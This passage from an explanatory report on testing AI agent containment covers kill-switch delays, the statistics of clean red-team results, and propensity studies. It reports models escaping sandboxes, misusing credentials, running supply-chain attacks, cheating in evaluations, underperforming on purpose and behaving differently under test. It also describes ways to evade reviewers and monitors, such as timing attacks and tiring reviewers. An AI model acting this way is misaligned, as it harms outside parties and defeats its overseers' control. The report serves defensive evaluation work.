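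The rule also allows the agent to keep working while staff investigate. Including the half hour that OpenAI allows for issuing the alert, the migration agent would keep working for an hour and take 200 actions. If the company can't undo the suspected action, pausing the agent before investigating would be safer.

OpenAI took much longer than an hour to stop a training run on 20 September, after the model reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that there was also confusion about whether to stop it.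 Detection worked well, but the migration agent would have taken 500 more actions during the delay.

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to make stopping faster. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the system checks whether a research job still has authorisation each time the job asks a model for output. The job stops receiving output within 35 seconds of a monitor's order to stop, enough time for about two of the migration agent's actions. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every job loses access to its model. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may continue without the model. A script that the agent had already started could therefore finish copying a table. OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or a count of the jobs it has stopped because of false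 alerts. The 35 seconds exclude the time taken to decide to stop a job, which is now probably the slowest part.

### A test agent that chooses its moment

An adversarial test of a checkpoint should tell the test agent the review schedule and let it choose when to act. Suppose an attack takes an hour. If reviews happen exactly every four hours, an agent that starts just after one will always finish before the next. If reviews happen at random, equally likely at any moment and averaging one every four hours, at least one will fall within that hour about 22% of the time. Both schedules require the same amount of reviewing on average. A test with randomly timed attacks would find less of a difference between them, because the attacker couldn't exploit the predictable schedule.

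The agent can also wait for the reviewer to tire. If the company's reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, they will catch about 17% of harmful requests near the start of a session and about 5% after 50 other prompts. A test that puts the harmful request near the start will therefore overstate the catch rate for an agent that waits. The test agent should also be able to influence the number and wording of the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

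The test should count whole runs as well as individual attempts, because an agent may be able to try again after a block. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions but the run ends only at the twentieth block, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 88%.

The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with their usual tools, deadlines and number of agents to watch. Harmful requests should also be rare, because reviewers who see an attack every few minutes will learn to expect one. Full realism would make the test very slow. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 400 a day will see a harmful one about every 25 working days. As a compromise, testers could plant one a day for each reviewer, so that 20 reviewers would judge 400 in four working weeks. The program can change only the text that the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's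 study, so that approving the request does no harm. The measured catch rate will probably still be somewhat too high, since planted requests would be 25 times as common as real harmful ones.

The testers then need to follow each attack past the reviewer's decision. They should record when the harmful action happened, when the first alert arrived, when somebody ordered a stop and when the last effect of the run ended, which may be well after the model's last output. In some runs they should also restore a saved state and compare it with a clean copy, to find anything the agent left behind.

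## What the numbers from a test support

Suppose the migration company runs its test agent 300 times with every limit in force, and no customer record ever leaves the network. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the limits failed in 0.5% of runs, the company would still see 300 clean runs about 22% of the time. It therefore has to work out how high the true rate could be before 300 clean runs would be surprising.

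### The upper limit after a clean test

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models.

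For 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 1%. If the real agent attacked in every run and the limits failed 1% of the time, the company could expect about 10 leaks in 1,000 migrations. Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs, as Kaur's figures show. The costs assume $1,500 per run:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $450,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $4.5 million |
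| 0.01% | 29,956 | $45 million |

Hardly any company could afford the last row, which would also take about 300,000 days of agent time.

To keep the upper limit at 3%, the company needs 99 runs if none fails, 157 if one fails and 257 if three fail. If three runs in 100 fail, the upper limit is 7.6%, so the measured failure rate of 3% is weak evidence that the true rate is within a 3% tolerance. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of trained control policies, recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. That saves money, but testers who stop as soon as the limit falls below their target give themselves several chances to pass. Before testing, they should choose a stopping rule that accounts for these repeated checks.

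The 95% means that if the true rate were at the 1% limit, 95% of such tests would include at least one failure, and 5% would mislead the company by coming out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test. Kaur measures how far a clean result should shift such beliefs. A record of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. The same record is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When failures are that rare, a clean record is likely at either rate and does little to distinguish between them.

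Comparing two sets of limits is even harder. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials of each set.

### Why 300 runs can count as 55

The formula is valid only if each run is an independent sample. But few companies can write 300 different ten-day tasks, so testers usually run a smaller number of tasks several times each. If one task includes an open route out of the network, most of its runs may fail, while a task without such a route may never fail. Testers therefore learn less from repeating a task than from running a new one.

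The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the within-task correlation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling. If ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and if ρ is 1, all runs of a task have the same result. With 30 tasks, 10 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to a little over 5%.

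Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and doesn't give a true count of independent runs. A better method lets each task have its own failure rate and models how those rates vary. If all 300 runs in this example are free of failures, a standard model of this kind, the beta-binomial, gives an upper limit of about 3.4% on the failure rate. If all runs of a task always had the same result, the test would amount to 30 observations and the limit would be 9.5%. None of these figures is low enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

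A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a set of retrieval questions, mostly based on 64 runs of each question. Those values are for correct answers, and the correlation for leaks of customer records could be different. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every run has the same result. They have to borrow a value from similar tests that did produce failures, or assume a high one.

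Other standard methods also give misleading results when no run fails. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions and were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results. If every run is clean, both methods give an error of zero, which would suggest perfect certainty. They are suitable for failure rates well above zero and for usefulness scores, although *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for clustered errors, more than the 30 tasks here.

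Usefulness scores need this care too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on software tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The loose and middle limits in the earlier example differed by 6 points, so part of that gap could be noise. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST recommend going beyond error bars and using explicit models that estimate each task's difficulty and separate the sources of variation.

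For a fixed number of runs, testers can estimate the average result most precisely by using more tasks and repeating each one less. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs. When differences between tasks account for most of the variation, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Testers also need to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each adjusted to the last, as a single trial because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial would need another expert who starts without knowing the first one's results. By that standard, a six-week red-team campaign is a single observation of what red teams can achieve, however many runs it includes.

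### Averages and agents that choose their moment

Suppose the company tests 100 tasks and finds an average failure rate of 1%. The limits may fail 1% of the time on every task, or they may fail every time on one task and never on the other 99. An agent that attacks on a randomly chosen task has a 1% chance of success either way. But in the second case, an agent that can recognise the weak task can attack only on that task and be certain to succeed.

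The company should therefore report the highest failure rate on any task under the best strategy found, along with that rate's upper limit. The formula for what the company wants from the test also uses the worst case over strategies. The company can report the average as well to describe the test, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the limits pass.

The failure rate on the worst task is much harder to measure than the average. Ten clean runs of a task rule out only failure rates above 26% on that task, so after 30 tasks with ten clean runs each, one of the tasks could still fail a quarter of the time. Ruling out failure rates above 1% on every task would take 299 clean runs of each, or 8,970 in all. The need for so many repeats conflicts with the advice to use many tasks and few repeats, which is right for estimating an average. A sensible compromise might be to run many tasks a few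 times, then spend the remaining runs on those where the test agent came closest to getting the records out.

Using the worst task can also overstate the risk, because the agent may not be able to tell which task is the worst. Testers can measure this by giving the test agent a series of tasks like the one it would meet in deployment and letting it choose when to attack. Each series counts as one trial, and the score is the share of series in which a record leaves. This is expensive, and there is no settled method. NIST's open questions about AI evaluation include how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability.

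Averages can hide changes in severity as well. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a defence against outsiders who try to take over an agent. The defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. Those counts are far too small to show that the defence made severe attacks more likely, but a company that saw only the success rate wouldn't know to investigate the increase.

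### Picking the worst of many noisy results

When a red team tests many strategies and reports the most successful one, the measured success rate tends to overstate that strategy's true rate. Suppose the team tries 40 strategies 100 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 3%. By chance, some will succeed once and others six or seven times. The highest measured rate will be about 7% on average, more than twice the true rate.

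*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, which Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. The best of *K* measured results overstates its true value by about (1 − *h*²)σκ, where σ is the spread of the measured results, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, all the variation is noise, so *h*² is 0. With σ at 1.7 points and κ at 2.16 for 40 strategies, the formula gives an overstatement of 3.7 points. The exact figure is higher, at 4.2 points, because small counts of failures don't follow a normal distribution very closely.

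The size of the effect depends on the amount of data. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a public ranking of 173 models on 500 software tasks and estimated that the two tied leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. The paper corrects the bias by resampling the tasks, which wouldn't help if every run were clean.

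A simpler remedy is to choose the strategy using one set of runs and measure it using another, much as CAISI did with tasks in its hijacking tests. In the example, 100 fresh runs of the apparent winner would give about 3% on average. If several strategies look similar, the red team should retest all of them, since the best one may have been unlucky the first time.

The same bias is more dangerous when the company chooses between sets of limits, because it then picks the set with the lowest measured failure rate instead of the highest. If ten sets are equally strong, the one with the best result was probably lucky, so its measured rate is probably too low. Fresh runs correct that error too, but they don't correct for strategies the red team missed. A reported figure that is too high for the best strategy tried can still be too low for the best one available.

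### Tasks and strategies outside the sample

A test in which no attack succeeds puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of task and strategy it included. If the red team ran 30,000 attacks, all by email, and every one failed, the company would have strong evidence about email but none about file uploads. More email attacks would not change that, which is one reason a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

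Kaur states more generally that a clean result on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate for another set unless something links the two. All the failures could come from inputs that the test almost never sampled but that occur constantly in deployment. For tasks, the company can create a link by drawing test tasks at random from its real list of jobs. According to Executive Gov, NIST's report makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

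Nobody has a complete list of strategies to draw from, and a hostile agent wouldn't choose at random anyway. The claim should therefore name the strategies the red team tried. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, is a good model for the wording. It reported no false positives among 20 components and an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate, but warned that this was no guarantee for untested kinds of component. The migration company could similarly write that "under the 40 strategies listed, the failure rate on tasks like these is below 3%".

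### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A company that runs thousands of migrations needs to know about failure rates far below 1%. Researchers can estimate how often some rare behaviours occur without tens of thousands of runs, but each method relies on assumptions that a hostile agent may break.

A model that refuses a request once may still comply one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a sample, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew, so the team could transform the ten highest values to fall roughly on a straight line and extend that line to larger numbers of requests. A sample of 1,000 requests can thus be used to forecast the probability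 of a harmful answer to the riskiest request among 100,000.

In one study, 86% of misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. Among forecasts for the riskiest request, made over a range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company with a fixed risk tolerance, since the true rate could be 3% when the forecast is 0.3%.

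The method assumes that requests in deployment come from the same source as those in the test and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They examined power-seeking and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere, but with multiple-choice questions instead of agents using tools. An agent that looks for weak points in its limits adapts constantly, and it may steer towards situations that the test rarely produced.

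Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to a given request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition needs. They sampled from altered versions of a model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted the answers to correct for the alteration. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another. They tested the method only on single answers from fairly small models, not on anything like a ten-day run with thousands of steps. It also requires access to the model's internal weights and a second model that correctly recognises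 harmful answers.

Testing an attack in stages can also save many runs. Suppose the migration agent has to obtain the customer records and then send them out, with one attempt at each stage. The testers could run 150 tests of the first stage and 150 of the second, giving the agent invented records at the start of each second-stage test. If all 300 runs are clean, the reasoning in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Reaching the same limit by testing the complete attack would take about 30,000 clean runs.

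The saving depends on two strong conditions. The agent must have no route that skips a stage, and the chance of success measured at each stage must hold whatever happened earlier in the run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that a limit on the average chance isn't enough. If one hidden condition, such as an administrator's absence, lets the agent through both stages in 1% of runs, the agent completes the attack in 1% of runs, a hundred times the calculated limit. The stage tests can't rule this out, because none of them covers both stages in the same run. The company would also need some complete runs and a good reason to think that the two stages share no weakness.

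### What a test report should state

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers. Only one result came with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials for a rate of harm, and none came with the information needed to judge how closely the trials were related. To check a claim about the migration agent's limits, a reader needs to know:

- the forbidden outcome, the version of the limits, the model behind the test agent and its budget
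- what counted as one trial, and the number of trials and failures for each task and strategy
- how the testers chose the tasks, and what within-task correlation they assumed and why
- the upper limit on the failure rate for the worst task as well as the average, with the confidence level
- every strategy the red team tried, and whether the reported rate comes from fresh runs
- when the testers decided to stop, and which runs they excluded
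- for any rate lower than the runs can support directly, the forecasting method and its assumptions

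## Whether the test agent can stand in for a capable, motivated one

Even a test report with every item on that list describes only the agent the red team built. The company will run a different agent and wants to know what would happen if that agent tried to take the customer records. To answer that from the test, the company has to infer that if the test agent couldn't get past the limits, a real agent that wanted to get past them couldn't either.

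A clean test result carries over to the real agent only if the test agent was at least as strong an attacker as the real agent could be. The test agent needs at least as much skill, effort, budget, knowledge of the limits and ability to coordinate with other agents. If it falls short on any of these, a clean result may show only that a weaker attacker failed.

### Checking the conditions

The most direct way to match the real agent's skill is to build the test agent from the same model. A company that buys its models can go further by running the migration on an older model and attacking the limits with the newest one. The older model is somewhat less useful, but the attacker is then probably more skilled than the agent it stands in for. A developer testing limits for its own newest model usually has no stronger attacker.

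Budget is easier to check because testers can count money, tokens and hours, and hours matter as much as money. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated company network, took 42.6 hours. A test that stopped every run after 24 hours would have missed at least half of those successes.

Testers can inform the test agent about the limits by giving it every document the blue team has, but the real agent may still learn things that nobody wrote down. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that AISI placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The migration company could let an honest copy of its agent spend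 a few days describing its surroundings, then compare that description with what the red team told the test agent.

Coordination is the condition testers are most likely to overlook. AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking tests from July 2026 in which one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, although nobody had given any of these agents a way to communicate.

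Testers normally restore a clean environment after each run so that they can treat the runs as independent. The reset also deletes anything one agent has left for the next. A red team therefore needs some runs in which several test agents share an environment without resets, and it should count each group of agents as one trial.

### Where the red team is stronger and where it is weaker

The red team's advantages over a real agent include inside information, people who suggest plans, and the freedom to fail repeatedly without anyone stopping it.

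But the red team has less time. Two hundred test runs of ten days each give it 2,000 days of agent time, while 1,000 real migrations would give deployed agents 10,000. The red team also works on a copy of the company's systems, which may lack a forgotten account or a careless supplier. And it can't attack people outside the company. In AISI's July tests, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. No responsible red team would do that to a stranger, so it has to simulate the person or leave the strategy out of its tests.

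The advantages and disadvantages apply to different strategies, so they don't simply cancel out. Inside information helps a lot with finding a mistake in a permission file, but much less with predicting whether a tired employee at a supplier would open a file. The company can therefore trust a clean result more for routes that run entirely through its own software than for routes that depend on outsiders.

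### A test agent that performs below its ability

A model may also attack less effectively than it could, sometimes because safety training makes it hold back. More worryingly, a model with an aim of its own may perform badly on purpose to make the limits look stronger than they are. Using the same model for the test agent and the real one would not prevent this, so the test would be least reliable for the kind of model the company most needs to test.

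Testers can check whether the model is holding back by planting a weakness of known difficulty. Suppose the blue team adds a faulty network rule, and the model finds it in 90% of runs when asked to audit the network for the defenders. If it finds the same fault in only 40% of runs when playing the attacker, it is probably holding back. The testers can't correct for this by multiplying the attack success rate by 90/40, since the model may hold back more on some strategies than on others. A model that recognised that the fault was planted could also pass the check by exploiting it and ignoring the real ones.

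Testers can also compare several attackers. If a newer model does worse than an older one that it beats on every other test of the same skills, the newer model's result is suspect. Training the test agent can help too, although a model could in principle avoid exploring the strategies that work. In 2025, UK AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Without a reliable method, the company should use attackers from more than one developer, since they are less likely to share a reason to hold back.

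Models sometimes attack well when told to. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra models could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI might have missed the ability to evade monitors if it had tested only the model's default behavior.

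### A later model that exceeds every attacker tested

The best attacker available today may be much weaker than the agent a company runs next year. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any at the hardest level.

Experts have found such jumps hard to predict. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it, and the fastest run cost about $50. The set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, so the forecast was somewhat better than it looks. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools around the model, larger budgets or human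 guidance could improve them.

A separate AISI test of Astra measured what the model did without instructions to misbehave. The institute gave models a security task in a simulation and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, against systems outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates:

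| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission beforehand and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

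A company that had run this test on GPT-5.5 would have seen a perfect record and learned little about the two later models. But the jump from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't measure ability alone, because a model completes an attack only if it chooses to attack and succeeds. Astra might have attacked more often, succeeded more often when it did, or both. AISI also names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and behaved differently.

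### Tests of what a model chooses to do

A propensity test measures whether a model chooses to cross a limit when nobody has told it to. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models harmless jobs, such as managing a company's email, in invented situations where only a harmful act would achieve the model's goal. Some models chose blackmail, which showed that models could make such a choice. But because Anthropic had deliberately removed the alternatives, the study's rates of harmful behavior are weak evidence of how often models would act this way in ordinary use.

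Anthropic published a larger test, called Siren, on 24 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation to full virtual machines. Anthropic weakened each sandbox with a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that was easy to find. The agent received a routine system administration task, which was sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Something useful, such as a credential, was outside. The prompts added urgency or asked for a thorough search, but never gave permission to leave. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains that an agent that got out landed in another sandbox with no connection to the real world.

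Anthropic made escape easy in Siren so that the result would depend on whether the model chose to escape. An adversarial test does almost the reverse. The red team decides in advance that the agent will attack, so the result depends on how strong the limits are. Siren therefore can't show whether a properly configured sandbox would hold, and an adversarial test can't show how often an agent would attack one.

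The four recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use, Anthropic's term for using what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would permit, occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for the older Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which the agent found a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this. Anthropic credits part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

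Anthropic also found that describing the sandbox and stating six rules in the system prompt reduced attempts to leave by 68% to 96%. With the rules in place, the recent models left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. The rules worked best on models that already behaved well, as one would expect of limits stated only in the prompt. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox lowered the rate of leaving by 7 to 33 percentage points.

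The remaining protection was automatic command review. Anthropic replayed the episodes of misaligned use, and the reviewer blocked the first command directed at the bait in 96% to 100% of them. Anthropic had tuned the reviewer on the same episodes, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The replay also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the reviewer.

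With the rules, the reporting tool and command review together, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Two models' completion rates also fell by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have done without leaving. If the 1,700 scenarios were independent, finding no misaligned use would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.2%. But they share 26 sandboxes, and if every scenario in a sandbox had the same result, the limit would be about 11%.

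Anthropic says that the Siren rates don't estimate how often its models would do this in real use. Every scenario contained a flaw and a temptation, which most real tasks don't. Different temptations could also change the ranking of the models. In an earlier post about searching for misbehaviour, Anthropic warned that models may differ partly because the search didn't find the version of a scenario that would affect each one.

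Rankings change between tests. In AISI's simulation, Astra behaved worse than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security vendor, also reports another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Astra's cases included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and turning off approval for individual actions. Probably neither model is better behaved in general, and each is more likely to cross limits under particular conditions. A company needs a propensity test on tasks much like its own.

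### When the model suspects a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. In Siren, the recent models raised this suspicion in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also behaved best, so Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion or training kept them within their limits.

Suppose a model misuses the bait in 1% of scenarios and suspects a test in 67%. If all the misuse happens in the other 33%, the misuse rate among unsuspecting runs is about 3%, which is three times the reported figure but still far below 25.8%. This assumes that the model writes down every suspicion. If it doesn't, some of the runs that look unsuspecting may not be, and the true rate without suspicion could be higher.

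Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, says other Anthropic experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). Anthropic also describes four incidents in which testers wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude acted against real systems. OpenAI reports a similar case, in which an invented target happened to share its name with a real website and the model broke into the real one.

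Testers therefore can't assume that the measured rate is too high or too low. They can report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. A better check is to run the same scenarios with more and fewer clues that they are tests and see whether the rate changes. Adversarial tests are less affected by this problem, because the red team has told the agent to attack whether or not the situation is real. But a model disposed to hide its ability may be more likely to do so if it detects that it is in a test.

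### The July runs

AISI's July tests provide some evidence of propensity, although they weren't designed to measure it. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, a human reviewer refused the malicious code.

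Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The average conceals a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. Some agents used what earlier agents had left behind, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

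The conditions also make the rate hard to apply elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI had told the agents which networks were in scope but, as OpenAI notes, not what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but the set-up doesn't fully explain the attacks. Some agents attacked real targets even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, and the other five models had the same internet access and didn't attack any.

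AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents believed they were acting in the real world and couldn't settle the question, so the July rate has the same ambiguity as Siren's.

The Decoder reports that AISI checked five models for cheating in its hacking evaluations and found that all of them cheated. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The cheating included both shortcuts and actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. A model that takes a shortcut in an exercise won't necessarily steal customer records, so a company shouldn't use these rates to estimate serious harm.

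### Multiplying the two factors

The chance that a run ends in the forbidden outcome is

*P*(harm) = *P*(tries) × *P*(succeeds | tries).

A propensity test estimates how often the agent tries, while an adversarial test has it try in every run and estimates how often it succeeds. If the migration agent tries in 1% of runs and succeeds in 3% of those, the chance of a leak is 0.03% per migration. Over 1,000 independent migrations, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%.

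The formula is always true, but a company can easily put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose one migration in ten runs over a holiday, when nobody reviews alerts. The agent attempts an attack in 5% of those runs and never otherwise, so it attempts one in 0.5% of all runs. An attack would succeed 40% of the time during a holiday and 1% of the time on other days, so the average success rate in a test with the same mix of runs is 4.9%. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 0.025% chance of a successful attack per run, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.2%, about eight times higher. The first figure is too low because the agent attacks only when it is most likely to succeed.

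Testers should therefore measure both factors with the same model, tasks, limits and reviewers. A Siren rate comes from sandboxes with an easy way out and no product safeguards, so testers shouldn't multiply it by a success rate from an adversarial test of well-configured limits. A model might try less often when it can see that the limits are strong, or search harder when the easy route is closed.

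The two tests must also use the same definition of a try. In Siren, looking outside is roughly 20 times as common as misaligned use. If the company counts every look as a try, the matching success rate is the share of those runs that end in a leak, including the many where the agent looks and then stops. A test agent ordered to steal the records never stops at looking, so its success rate fits only the narrower definition, which counts only misaligned use as a try.

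Migrations that use the same model may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a hidden aim that appears only in real work, in which case every run tries, and a 99% chance that it never tries. The average number of leaks over 1,000 migrations is still 0.3, but there is now a 99% chance of no leaks and a 1% chance of about 30. A propensity test wouldn't detect an aim that appears only in real work, so the company would have to estimate that 1% chance from other evidence.

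### How much to assume about the agent

Some developers and evaluators would rather not depend on *P*(tries) because it is so hard to measure. One of AISI's lessons from July is that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic's post on containing its products describes setting a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, which should hold whether a user, an attacker or the model itself causes a problem. A company that assumes every model will attack needs to measure only how often attacks succeed, and evaluation awareness matters much less.

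This approach does not loosen restrictions for a model that misbehaves far less than its predecessor, so a company would have to place the same restrictions on Mythos 5.2 as on Mythos 5. Strict limits on a well-behaved agent may prevent a lot of useful work for a small gain in safety. The approach still needs a test agent that can stand in for the real one, because a weak attacker makes the success rate look too low, regardless of how often the real agent would try.

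OpenAI instead makes its controls depend on measured ability. Before releasing Astra, it explained that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework if, for example, it can find and develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In August it said that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra and described the steps it was taking in response. Acting before the level is certain is sensible because tests establish only a model's minimum ability. The approach saves effort on weak models, but a model that underperforms in the tests could be given weaker controls than it needs.

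Others doubt that testing before deployment can be the main safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before using the model widely inside the company, but that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use. Long runs are hard to test in a day. The institute considers such tests necessary but would rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. AISI similarly describes how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown as an open technical question.

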